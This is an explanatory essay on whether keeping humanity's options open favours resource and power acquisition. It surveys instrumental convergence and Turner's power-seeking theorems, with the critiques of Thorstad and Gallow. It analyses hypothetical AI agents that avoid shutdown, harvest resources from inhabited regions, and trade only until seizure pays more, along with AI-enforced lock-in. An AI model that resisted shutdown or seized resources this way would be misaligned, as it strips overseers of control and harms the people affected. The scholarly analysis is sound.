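# Does keeping humanity's options open favour acquiring resources and power?

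## What is option preservation, and why is it suspected of being power-seeking?

Option preservation is the aim of keeping future choices available. An option is a future that some particular person, group or machine could still bring about. Economists and philosophers use the term "option value" for the extra value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge. Some philosophers who study the long-term future apply the idea to humanity as a whole, and from there to artificial intelligence. They argue that people disagree about what is good, and that AI may soon make some choices permanent. They conclude that the first transformative AI systems should help keep choices open until people know more, rather than serve anyone's settled view of the good. Transformative systems are those able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

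Whoever has more money, energy, territory and authority can usually bring about more futures. An agent tasked with keeping options open might therefore behave much like an agent that simply wants power.

### Why wait at all?

Suppose a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that even if everybody agreed on the wish, there would be a grave danger that they might choose a future that seemed the most desirable at the time but was in fact dismally flawed. Many of the ideal societies that past writers confidently described look repellent to their descendants, which is some reason to take this danger seriously.

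Past mistakes of this kind mostly wore off, because the people who made them died and their successors wanted something else. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could keep such mistakes in place after their makers die. In its scenario, a dominant government or company trains an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives the AI authority over the machines that do the policing and fighting, and stores copies of the AI in many places so that no single accident destroys it. It periodically reloads the original copy to check that later versions have kept the same goals. The constitution could then operate indefinitely.

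The result would be lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions persist for an extremely long time and are very hard to change. On a small scale, a charity's founding deed might forbid the trustees to alter its purpose, so that the founder's opinions bind people born a century later. The Forethought essay instead uses a definition by degrees from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society locks in when the range of ways it might plausibly turn out becomes much smaller. This definition has no sharp threshold, and it covers rulers who could change course but never will. Nobody has a way to measure how much will be locked in this century, but the essay gives one philosopher's guess that the century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

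Lock-in may not need a world government either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates populations in which personal AI assistants follow their users' past preferences while the norms around them change. The main risks it identifies are value lock-in and "normative mode collapse", a loss of variety in the norms people hold. A simulation like this shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that it will happen.

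### From option value to viatopia

The usual starting point is an argument Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2013. He reasons that people who are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, their ability to recognise value and to steer the future by it. He thinks the best available way to do so is to ensure that there will be a later humanity with "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely". This requires avoiding existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for good.

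So in Bostrom's argument, option value depends on humanity being capable, which includes having material means. He wants humanity to gain better judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, and more technology and physical resources, without corrupting its values. He writes that coordination, technology and resources "expand the option set available to humanity". Bostrom, an advocate of preserving options, therefore linked them to power from early on. He adds that the shortest path to these gains may not be the best one.

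Some plans for humanity's future include a period of waiting called the "long reflection". 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018) suggests that it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection before humanity spreads to the stars, so that it doesn't carry its present moral mistakes along. The philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase strategy in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which the online essay *What is existential security?* quotes at length. Humanity would first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then undertake the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential.

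Estimates of how long a long reflection would last vary widely. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry, lists Ord's "centuries (or more)", "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. The length matters because risk accumulates. Ord calculates that at a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another ten thousand years on average, which is less than the reflection Greaves and colleagues have in mind. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90%. A long reflection therefore needs somebody to run safeguards that hold, and keep improving, for longer than recorded history. Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson object that building such safeguards would already require irreversible choices.

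In January 2026 William MacAskill, by then at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a more general idea. *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", as a halfway stage for society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody can yet describe that future. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians pick an end-state and aim at it, with the poor record already mentioned. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill sees much to like in that, but expects superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain) to bring many huge problems at once. A society would then have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and solving problems one at a time gives no way to decide which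 matters more.

"Preserving optionality" is one item on MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might contain. The list also includes goods that would help a society whatever it aimed at, such as material abundance, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Stability is in some tension with optionality, since MacAskill would keep most futures open by closing the few in which someone abolishes that openness. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he compared the idea to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for deliberating and experimenting and left the outcome to later generations.

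These statements describe what humanity should do and are not instructions to AI systems. They are relevant to AI because, as MacAskill told Wiblin, people will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, so the character of those systems will affect how societies reflect on their largest choices. He would give them some prosocial drives and perhaps a very broad, uncontroversial picture of good outcomes, but would not have them promote a particular moral view.

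### Two readings of "keep options open"

A family inherits an old house and cannot agree what to do with it. They might agree only that nobody may demolish or sell it until they have talked it through. Or they might buy the plots on either side, add a second storey, and get permission for every use any of them could one day want. Either way, they could say that they are keeping their options open.

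The family that forbids demolition follows the protective reading of option preservation, which rules out actions that would make important futures permanently impossible. The family that buys up the street follows the maximising reading, which aims to make as many futures as possible reachable. The two readings differ most clearly when nothing is under threat, because the protective family then has nothing more to do, while the maximising family still has a reason to buy more plots.

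The literature supports both readings. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) offers protective examples: a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and clauses that force governments to reauthorise major treaties on digital rights and space resources. Bostrom wants more technology and physical resources because they enlarge the option set, which is closer to the maximising reading. MacAskill introduces viatopia with two images. One, a teenager who gets a good education without knowing what to do in life, is also closer to the maximising reading. The other, lost travellers who climb to higher ground, fits neither reading well, because the climb improves their view of the routes they already have and need not add any.

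It also matters whose options are being preserved. If one sister buys the neighbouring plots in her own name, her options grow, but the rest of the family's may shrink. A ban on settling space takes an option from those ready to launch now, but keeps one for people who would otherwise arrive to find everything claimed. The slogan "keep options open" can describe an AI that preserves its own options or one that preserves humanity's, although the two are very different.

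### Why resources come into it

A person may want a friend's company for its own sake (final value) and want the bus fare only to get there (instrumental value). Power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, is instrumentally valuable to nearly everyone. For example, somebody with savings, a driving licence and useful friends can do more of whatever they later want.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this commonplace into a prediction about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is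 off. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess. It has no malice, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

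Even an agent with modest goals may have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that plan the planet's affairs and defences that guard it. One successful self-copying probe would start the whole expansion, so even slight benefits could justify launching it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to recount them, if it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom adds that acquisition may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't expand easily or that faces rivals of similar strength.

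David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates the claim that power would be useful for many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. He says money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity is stronger still, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. It formalises power in several ways and argues that each version is a convergent instrumental goal, though to different degrees.

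Thorstad's gap between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues may be narrower for an agent whose goal is option preservation itself. The chess robot values resources for the sake of chess, and a second goal could outweigh them, whereas an agent that maximises reachable futures directly pursues the general ability to get things done. Other aims might still hold such an agent back, and much depends on whose reachable futures it counts. Alexander Turner and colleagues start instead from goals in general, with theorems meant to show that for "most" goals, in a technical sense, keeping options open is conducive to power.

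### The charge in five steps

Spelled out, the suspicion is an argument:

1. An agent that adopts the aim ranks situations by what someone can reach from them.
2. What someone can reach grows with their resources and control.
3. So the aim rewards the acquisition of resources and control.
4. Final values differ in how much they gain from acquisition.
5. So the aim is not neutral between final values.

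Some values benefit more than others from extra resources. Suppose one group wants to live quietly in its own valley according to its own customs, and another wants there to be as many happy people as possible. The first group's value is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fulfil it almost completely. The second group's value is scope-sensitive, meaning that more resources continue to fulfil it substantially further. If humanity's resources increase a millionfold, the second group gets vastly more of what it wants, while the first gains little, if anything.

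The conclusion would weaken the case for option preservation, whose main attraction is that it seems neutral. People who disagree about what is good are supposed to be able to agree to wait. If waiting favours people whose values are scope-sensitive, people with other values have reason to object.

Each step can be disputed. Someone who holds the protective reading can say that the aim only forbids situations that close off something important and doesn't rank the rest. The link between reach and resources also has exceptions. Bostrom gives the example of a civilisation that discovers an easily made weapon of mass destruction before it has learned to coordinate, which gains a capability but may lose its future as a result. Even where the link holds, one actor's acquisitions can reduce everybody else's options, so an aim defined by humanity's reach need not favour them. The contrast between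 satiable and scope-sensitive values may also be less stark than the valley suggests, if people with modest wants need large resources to feel secure.

The word "neutral" has two senses. An aim has neutrality of aim if nobody adopted it in order to favour a particular final value. It has neutrality of effect if it does not in fact help some final values more than others. For example, a town that builds a road for everyone helps residents with cars most, even though the council did not intend to favour them. The charge against option preservation, if it succeeds, shows that it lacks neutrality of effect. Whether this wrongs the people whose values it helps less is a separate question.

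## What do the theorems prove about keeping options open?

The suspicion that keeping options open is a form of power-seeking assumes that having options is linked to having power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that a version of this link holds for idealised agents with goals of every kind.

### States, actions, rewards and patience

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which resemble one-player board games. The agent stands on one of a finite number of squares, called states. Each turn it chooses an action, which moves it to another square or leaves it where it is, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. The result depends only on the current square and the action. A reward function assigns each square a number, which the agent collects for every turn it spends there. This function represents the agent's goal, so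 changing the numbers changes the goal but not the board.

The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and with γ at 0.99 it counts about nine-tenths as much. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total.

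An option in this setting is the full pattern of how often and how soon the agent would visit each state if it followed a given policy. These options all belong to the agent. The model includes other people, if at all, only as part of how the environment behaves.

The main example begins in a hall with three one-way exits. One leads to shutdown, a terminal state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the right with two places, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely or move between them. The third leads to a room on the left that also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If it moves to the other, it has to move straight back.

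### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues turn the ability to achieve a wide range of goals into a number, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward there. V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted optimally for the goal R. E is an average over many possible goals, which the person doing the measuring has to choose. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount weights from the next step onwards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

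One can read POWER as a measure of readiness. It is the reward per step that the agent can expect if it learns its goal only after arriving in state s and then acts optimally.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state's reward averages 1/2. An agent in that state collects the same reward forever, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

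In the right-hand room, the agent sees two rewards, goes to the larger and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws is below x only if both draws are below x, which has probability x². Its density is therefore 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. So both places in the right-hand room have a POWER of 2/3.

Suppose the agent starts in the left-hand room, in the place where it can stay. If that place has the larger reward, the agent remains there. If the other place does, the agent moves there on the first step, has to return on the second, and keeps alternating. On odd-numbered steps it therefore collects the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered steps it is always in its starting place, where the reward averages 1/2. Weighting the steps by γ gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5. For a very impatient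 agent, POWER approaches 2/3, the same as in the unrestricted room, because only the next step counts. For a very patient one, it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58.

If the agent can go straight to any of n places and stay, the same calculation gives it a POWER of n/(n + 1) under uniform rewards. Ten places give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99, so going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than 0.01. An agent that maximised POWER would gain a lot from its second and third destinations and almost nothing from its thousandth, though it would still prefer a thousand to a hundred if it gave up nothing to get the extra ones. These figures depend on which goals one averages over. Averaging over goals that reward only shutdown would give shutdown the most POWER.

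The formula also assumes perfect play, so it can overstate an agent's power. Some choice of numbers would win next week's lottery, but that doesn't give a ticket buyer the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that replaces perfect play with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, which has five final destinations and uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the layout and acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the destinations, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. The environment stays the same, so the agent gains power by learning, without acquiring anything. MacAskill's lost travellers, who climb to higher ground for a better view, also gain power in this sense.

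### Counting goals by relabelling them

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most goals" needs a definition. The theorems compare each goal with its own relabelled versions, which avoids making the answer depend on a chosen probability distribution over goals.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a nearby ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. A goal gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders.

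| Killed by the ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Killed by the ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Killed by the ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six versions and a fruit is best in four. The same would happen with any three different numbers. If a goal ranks death first, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a goal that ranks the cherry first, and swapping the values of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple first. Every goal that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival, and no two goals that favour death share a counterpart.

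A goal's orbit is the set of all its relabelled versions. In the technical sense, one action beats another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set of options can tie but never lose, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. They apply the same test to probability distributions over goals by relabelling the states a distribution refers to.

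Every relabelling counts equally, although designers are more likely to give a machine some goals than others. Thorstad objects that we can infer little from such a count about how any particular agent will behave.

### When keeping options open is the best move

The central result on options is Proposition 6.9. An agent in state s chooses between two actions, a and b. The main condition is that the options after a contain a copy of the options after b. This means that, by swapping some pairs of states, one can turn every option that b leaves open into an option that a leaves open. The proposition then has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

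1. If the agent cannot get back to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b, for most distributions over goals.
2. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions now (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, for most distributions over goals.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate, for impatient and patient agents alike. If a offers an extra option that is uniquely best for at least one goal, then for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, the vote is not a tie in at least one orbit, and b does not have the same advantage over a.

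The two rooms meet all of these conditions. Swapping each place on the left with its counterpart on the right turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it can do on the right. The agent can't return to the hall, and each room has only one entrance. The right room also gives the agent an extra option, settling in the second place, which is the best plan for a goal that rewards only that place. Going right is therefore optimal for more goals than going left.

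The proposition needs two conclusions because the action that is best for most goals doesn't always lead to the state with the most POWER. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. But north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. POWER averages how well the agent would do across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

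The requirement that one set of options contain a copy of the other is also hard to meet. Turner and colleagues concede in *Optimal Policies* that environments rarely have the exact symmetries the proposition requires, and that irregular randomness can break them. If neither set contains a copy of the other, the proposition does not rank them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power, which may limit how much the idea predicts.

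Where the conditions hold, the proposition covers some modest behaviour. If a robot is crossing a room that contains a vase, breaking the vase would strictly reduce what the robot can do later, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. The robot acquires nothing by leaving the vase alone. The same mathematics applies to choosing the larger room, although that looks like the maximising reading of option preservation, while leaving the vase alone looks like the protective reading.

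### Long-run destinations and shutdown

Turner and colleagues also prove a result with an easier condition, for agents that are as patient as possible (γ = 1). Such an agent cares only about its average reward per step over an endless future. That average is unaffected by rewards collected on the way and depends only on where the agent ends up, which may be a single state where it stays or a cycle that it repeats for ever.

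Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its present state. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be strictly best for some goal. Then, for most distributions over goals, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an optimal pattern. The routes to the two sets need not resemble each other, so the theorem applies to many more environments than Proposition 6.9 does.

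According to one corollary, if an agent could end up in more than one resting place, then for any given one of them, most goals tend to lead the agent to finish somewhere else. This applies even to ordinary places, such as the exact centre of a room. A robot could stand there for ever, but most goals give it no reason to finish there rather than somewhere else. It may still pass through the centre on its way.

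Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it. If designers represent shutdown as a terminal state, an agent that tends to end up elsewhere has to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into the ghost reaches only one final state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. The argument doesn't require the agent to value survival, because shutdown is just one of many states where it could end up.

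The theorem about destinations holds exactly only at γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so a move that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The researchers left it to later work to determine whether such a move also remains the most likely to be optimal. They conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

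### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that these results don't require optimality, so they can apply to real agents, none of which act perfectly. The requirement is that someone could redirect the agent by changing a setting, such as its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that makes it favour the first set, some relabelling of that setting makes it favour the second.

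A satisficer is an agent that picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. Suppose that in the Pac-Man example, any outcome worth at least 3 is good enough. In the two versions of the goal that give death a value of 0, only the fruits qualify, so the satisficer is certain to survive. In the other four versions, death and one fruit both qualify and the satisficer is equally likely to pick either, so death is never more likely than survival. Similar results hold for agents that usually choose better outcomes but sometimes make mistakes, for agents that consider a few outcomes at random and take the best, and even for agents that always aim for the worst. The theorem does not cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

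The 2022 theorem also quantifies this tendency. Suppose every setting that leads to the smaller set has n relabelled versions that lead to the larger set, with no overlap between them. Then in each orbit, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. If going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, at least 500 times as many goals favour going right as favour going left. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) concludes more generally that a greater share of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

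How far one can redirect an agent by changing its rewards depends partly on the agent's competence. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects keys and swords while avoiding traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword further on, and will leave if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore show stronger tendencies to keep options open. They also list cases in which the results are no cause for concern, such as when an agent's goals match human interests.

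A further difficulty is that training selects goals rather than drawing them at random from all possible relabellings. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. More than one goal can fit. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit the agent's experience. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

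Suppose a trained agent enters a completely new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training has not fixed the rewards of the new states, so swapping them produces another goal that still fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly makes carrying on better, because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If n states qualify for such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the bound is 90%.

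A state qualifies only if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds one, so the result depends on the discount factor γ, which is higher for a more patient agent. If the agent first reaches a state on the tenth step and can then stay there, the state qualifies once γ is above about 0.83. If the agent first reaches it on the hundredth step, γ has to be above about 0.97. Krakovna and Kramar state that their proof assumes the agent has learned a goal, and that this goal is a uniformly random pick from those that fit the training. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training from the new situation, and that no reward is negative.

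### A model with resources in it

The results so far concern the number and arrangement of states that an agent can reach, and don't explicitly include money, energy or land. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources directly in its model.

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources from a pool among the regions, and the resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the total.

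Such a region may contain a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a course of action that needs some resources to begin with, never leaves the agent with fewer, and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are the paper's example, since they take energy to build and later return more. If the best plan leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch, the agent can add it to the plan without lowering its score, so some optimal plan takes resources from the region.

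This shows only that the agent might do so, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it must. If resources from the region would make possible a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could achieve there without extra resources, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. For example, suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without extra resources, and 130 with what it could extract from an inhabited valley. If its scores for the best and worst possible states of the valley differ by less than 30 points, every optimal plan still takes resources from the valley. If they differ by 30 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

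Even with richer regions available, such as the asteroid belt, an agent still gains by harvesting the valley unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would on Earth, where each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, they argue, the agent will trade with the inhabitants for as long as trade brings in more than seizure would, which may not be very long if the agent is powerful enough.

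An agent that cares about a region won't necessarily leave it alone either. In a toy "Bit Universe", each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of the region's bits. If it cares about the region, it turns the bits into ones or burns them, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, people who lived there and liked the region's original pattern would lose it.

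These conclusions depend on several strong assumptions. The agent always finds the best plan, which in effect requires it to know exactly how the universe works. It stands outside that universe, so it cannot damage itself unless the modeller adds a special rule. The regions affect one another only through the resource pool. Only the final state counts, so the agent has no reason to hurry. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused and the model leaves out discoveries that would endanger it. Rival agents appear only as predictable features of a region. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* critically examines this model, among other results.

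Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume the link between resources and options that Turner and colleagues could only conjecture. They define resources as whatever makes further actions possible, so an agent that gains resources can do at least as much as before. Their theorems establish when an agent will acquire resources.

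## Do the theorems show that keeping options open leads to taking resources?

The suspicion that keeping humanity's options open favours acquiring resources and power depends on three inferences about AI that the theorems do not establish: from having options to holding resources, from holding some resources to dominating everyone else, and from an agent's own options to humanity's. Similarly, a shopkeeper who renews her lease keeps an option open, but it doesn't follow that she will buy the building, go on to buy the whole street, or leave her neighbours with fewer choices.

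### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to a claim about resources. They imagine designers who plan to deactivate an agent if it misbehaves, and their results suggest that most agents maximising average reward would prevent deactivation if they physically could. They then conjecture, without proof, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER disempower others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

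Thorstad objects that results about shutdown support the wrong part of the case for AI catastrophe. That case begins with the claim that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. A sceptic may answer that people could switch such systems off. The results about shutdown address this reply by helping to explain why an attempt to disempower humanity might succeed, but they give no reason to expect that AI systems will make the attempt.

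Someone could try to repair the argument by saying that an agent needs as many resources as possible to preserve its options, both to widen what it can do and to stop humans from using those resources against it. Thorstad replies that an agent can value options, and sometimes pursue them, without wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe. Pointing out that the agents in the theorems already seek POWER doesn't help either, because an agent might seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

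The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does take resources from regions it cares about little or not at all. In an earlier working paper, Thorstad classes this as a result about normative trade-offs. It might well be catastrophic if real agents gave people's interests so little weight, but the dispute is about whether they would.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the link between options and resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly generated goals choosing between two positions. A feature of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney measures a position's power by the range of probabilities the agent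 could give to different outcomes from there. If one position offers everything the other does and something extra, power is strictly convergent, but the choice isn't certain because the agent may not care about the extra. If the better position extends the range in every direction, power is absolutely convergent, because any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes gains something.

Money, energy and computing power would extend an agent's range of options in every direction if they made the agent more effective at any aim. Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close some possibilities while opening others. Someone who takes a demanding job gains a salary but loses free afternoons. Neither the life with the job nor the life without it contains all the options of the other, so the simplest of these results don't apply.

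Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a different model and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It gives a superintelligent agent random desires by randomly scoring how strongly the agent desires each possible world, with no world expected to score higher than any other. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's power stations and the other is to leave them alone.

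A bias does appear when an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that its favourite comes after the first day, so it will probably wait. Gallow accepts that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later.

But the bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk losing all of them, so it is not a drive to make sure that choices remain. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the plans available at the start begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance, and has random desires about the results, will probably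 play. Its chance of surviving ten rounds would be about 16%.

### What does a count of goals say about one agent?

Thorstad tests the reasoning about shutdown by changing the environment. In the hall with three exits, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state in Dreamland stands for something harmless, such as counting a particular sheep.

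If Dreamland is large enough, and the agent can also stay in any of its states, Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem on keeping options open then implies that, for most distributions over goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room. Suppose Dreamland has 95 states, the old shutdown state is still available, and every state's reward is an independent draw from the same range. Only five other states could be part of a long-run destination, namely shutdown and two in each room. A completely patient agent would therefore choose Dreamland for at least 95% of goals.

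Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then designers could easily make agents harmless by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would treat Dreamland as a single uninteresting outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But anyone who gives it must concede that the number of states does not settle what an agent prefers, and the number of states was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

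His third objection concerns the relabelled goals themselves. He gives an agent a particular set of values: 3 for shutdown, 2 for each place on the left and 1 for each place on the right. The hall and the entrances to the two rooms, which the agent only passes through, are worth 0. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping two of the numbers can change that:

| Shutdown | Places on the left | Places on the right | Best exit for a patient agent |
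|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Left |

There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight numbers among the eight states. For a completely patient agent, shutdown is the single best exit in 321 of them, or about 19%. But the agent in the first row acts only on its own values. To predict its behaviour from the count, we would have to show that it could easily have ended up with one of the other 1,679 arrangements.

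Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him prefer robbery, but his upbringing could not easily have given him that preference. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that three-quarters of the rearranged goals favour a crime, but it does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained in reasonable environments, would not need luck to prefer shutdown to harming people.

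How widely this reply applies depends on what training determines. The rearrangements are more plausible in the unfamiliar situations that Krakovna and Kramar consider, but Thorstad disputes their assumption that the agent's goal is a random pick from those that fit its training. In his earlier paper, he makes a related complaint that designers barely appear in these models. We want to know what happens when people choose an agent's rewards with some care, but the theorems describe rewards chosen without any judgement.

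Turner has also become more cautious about inferring an agent's goals from its rewards. In a note above an article by Jacob Stavrianos, whose research he mentored, Turner calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. Rewards shape what a system learns during training, but the system need not end up wanting reward. A count of reward functions is therefore not necessarily a count of the goals trained agents might have.

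### From some resources to domination

Nearly everybody would find a billion pounds useful, but few people try to become billionaires. Gallow gives the ordinary reasons: trying takes time, it may fail, and people might prefer to do something else. Having more options can also be a burden, because they take longer to think through and people with less may become resentful. Gallow argues that saying these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want.

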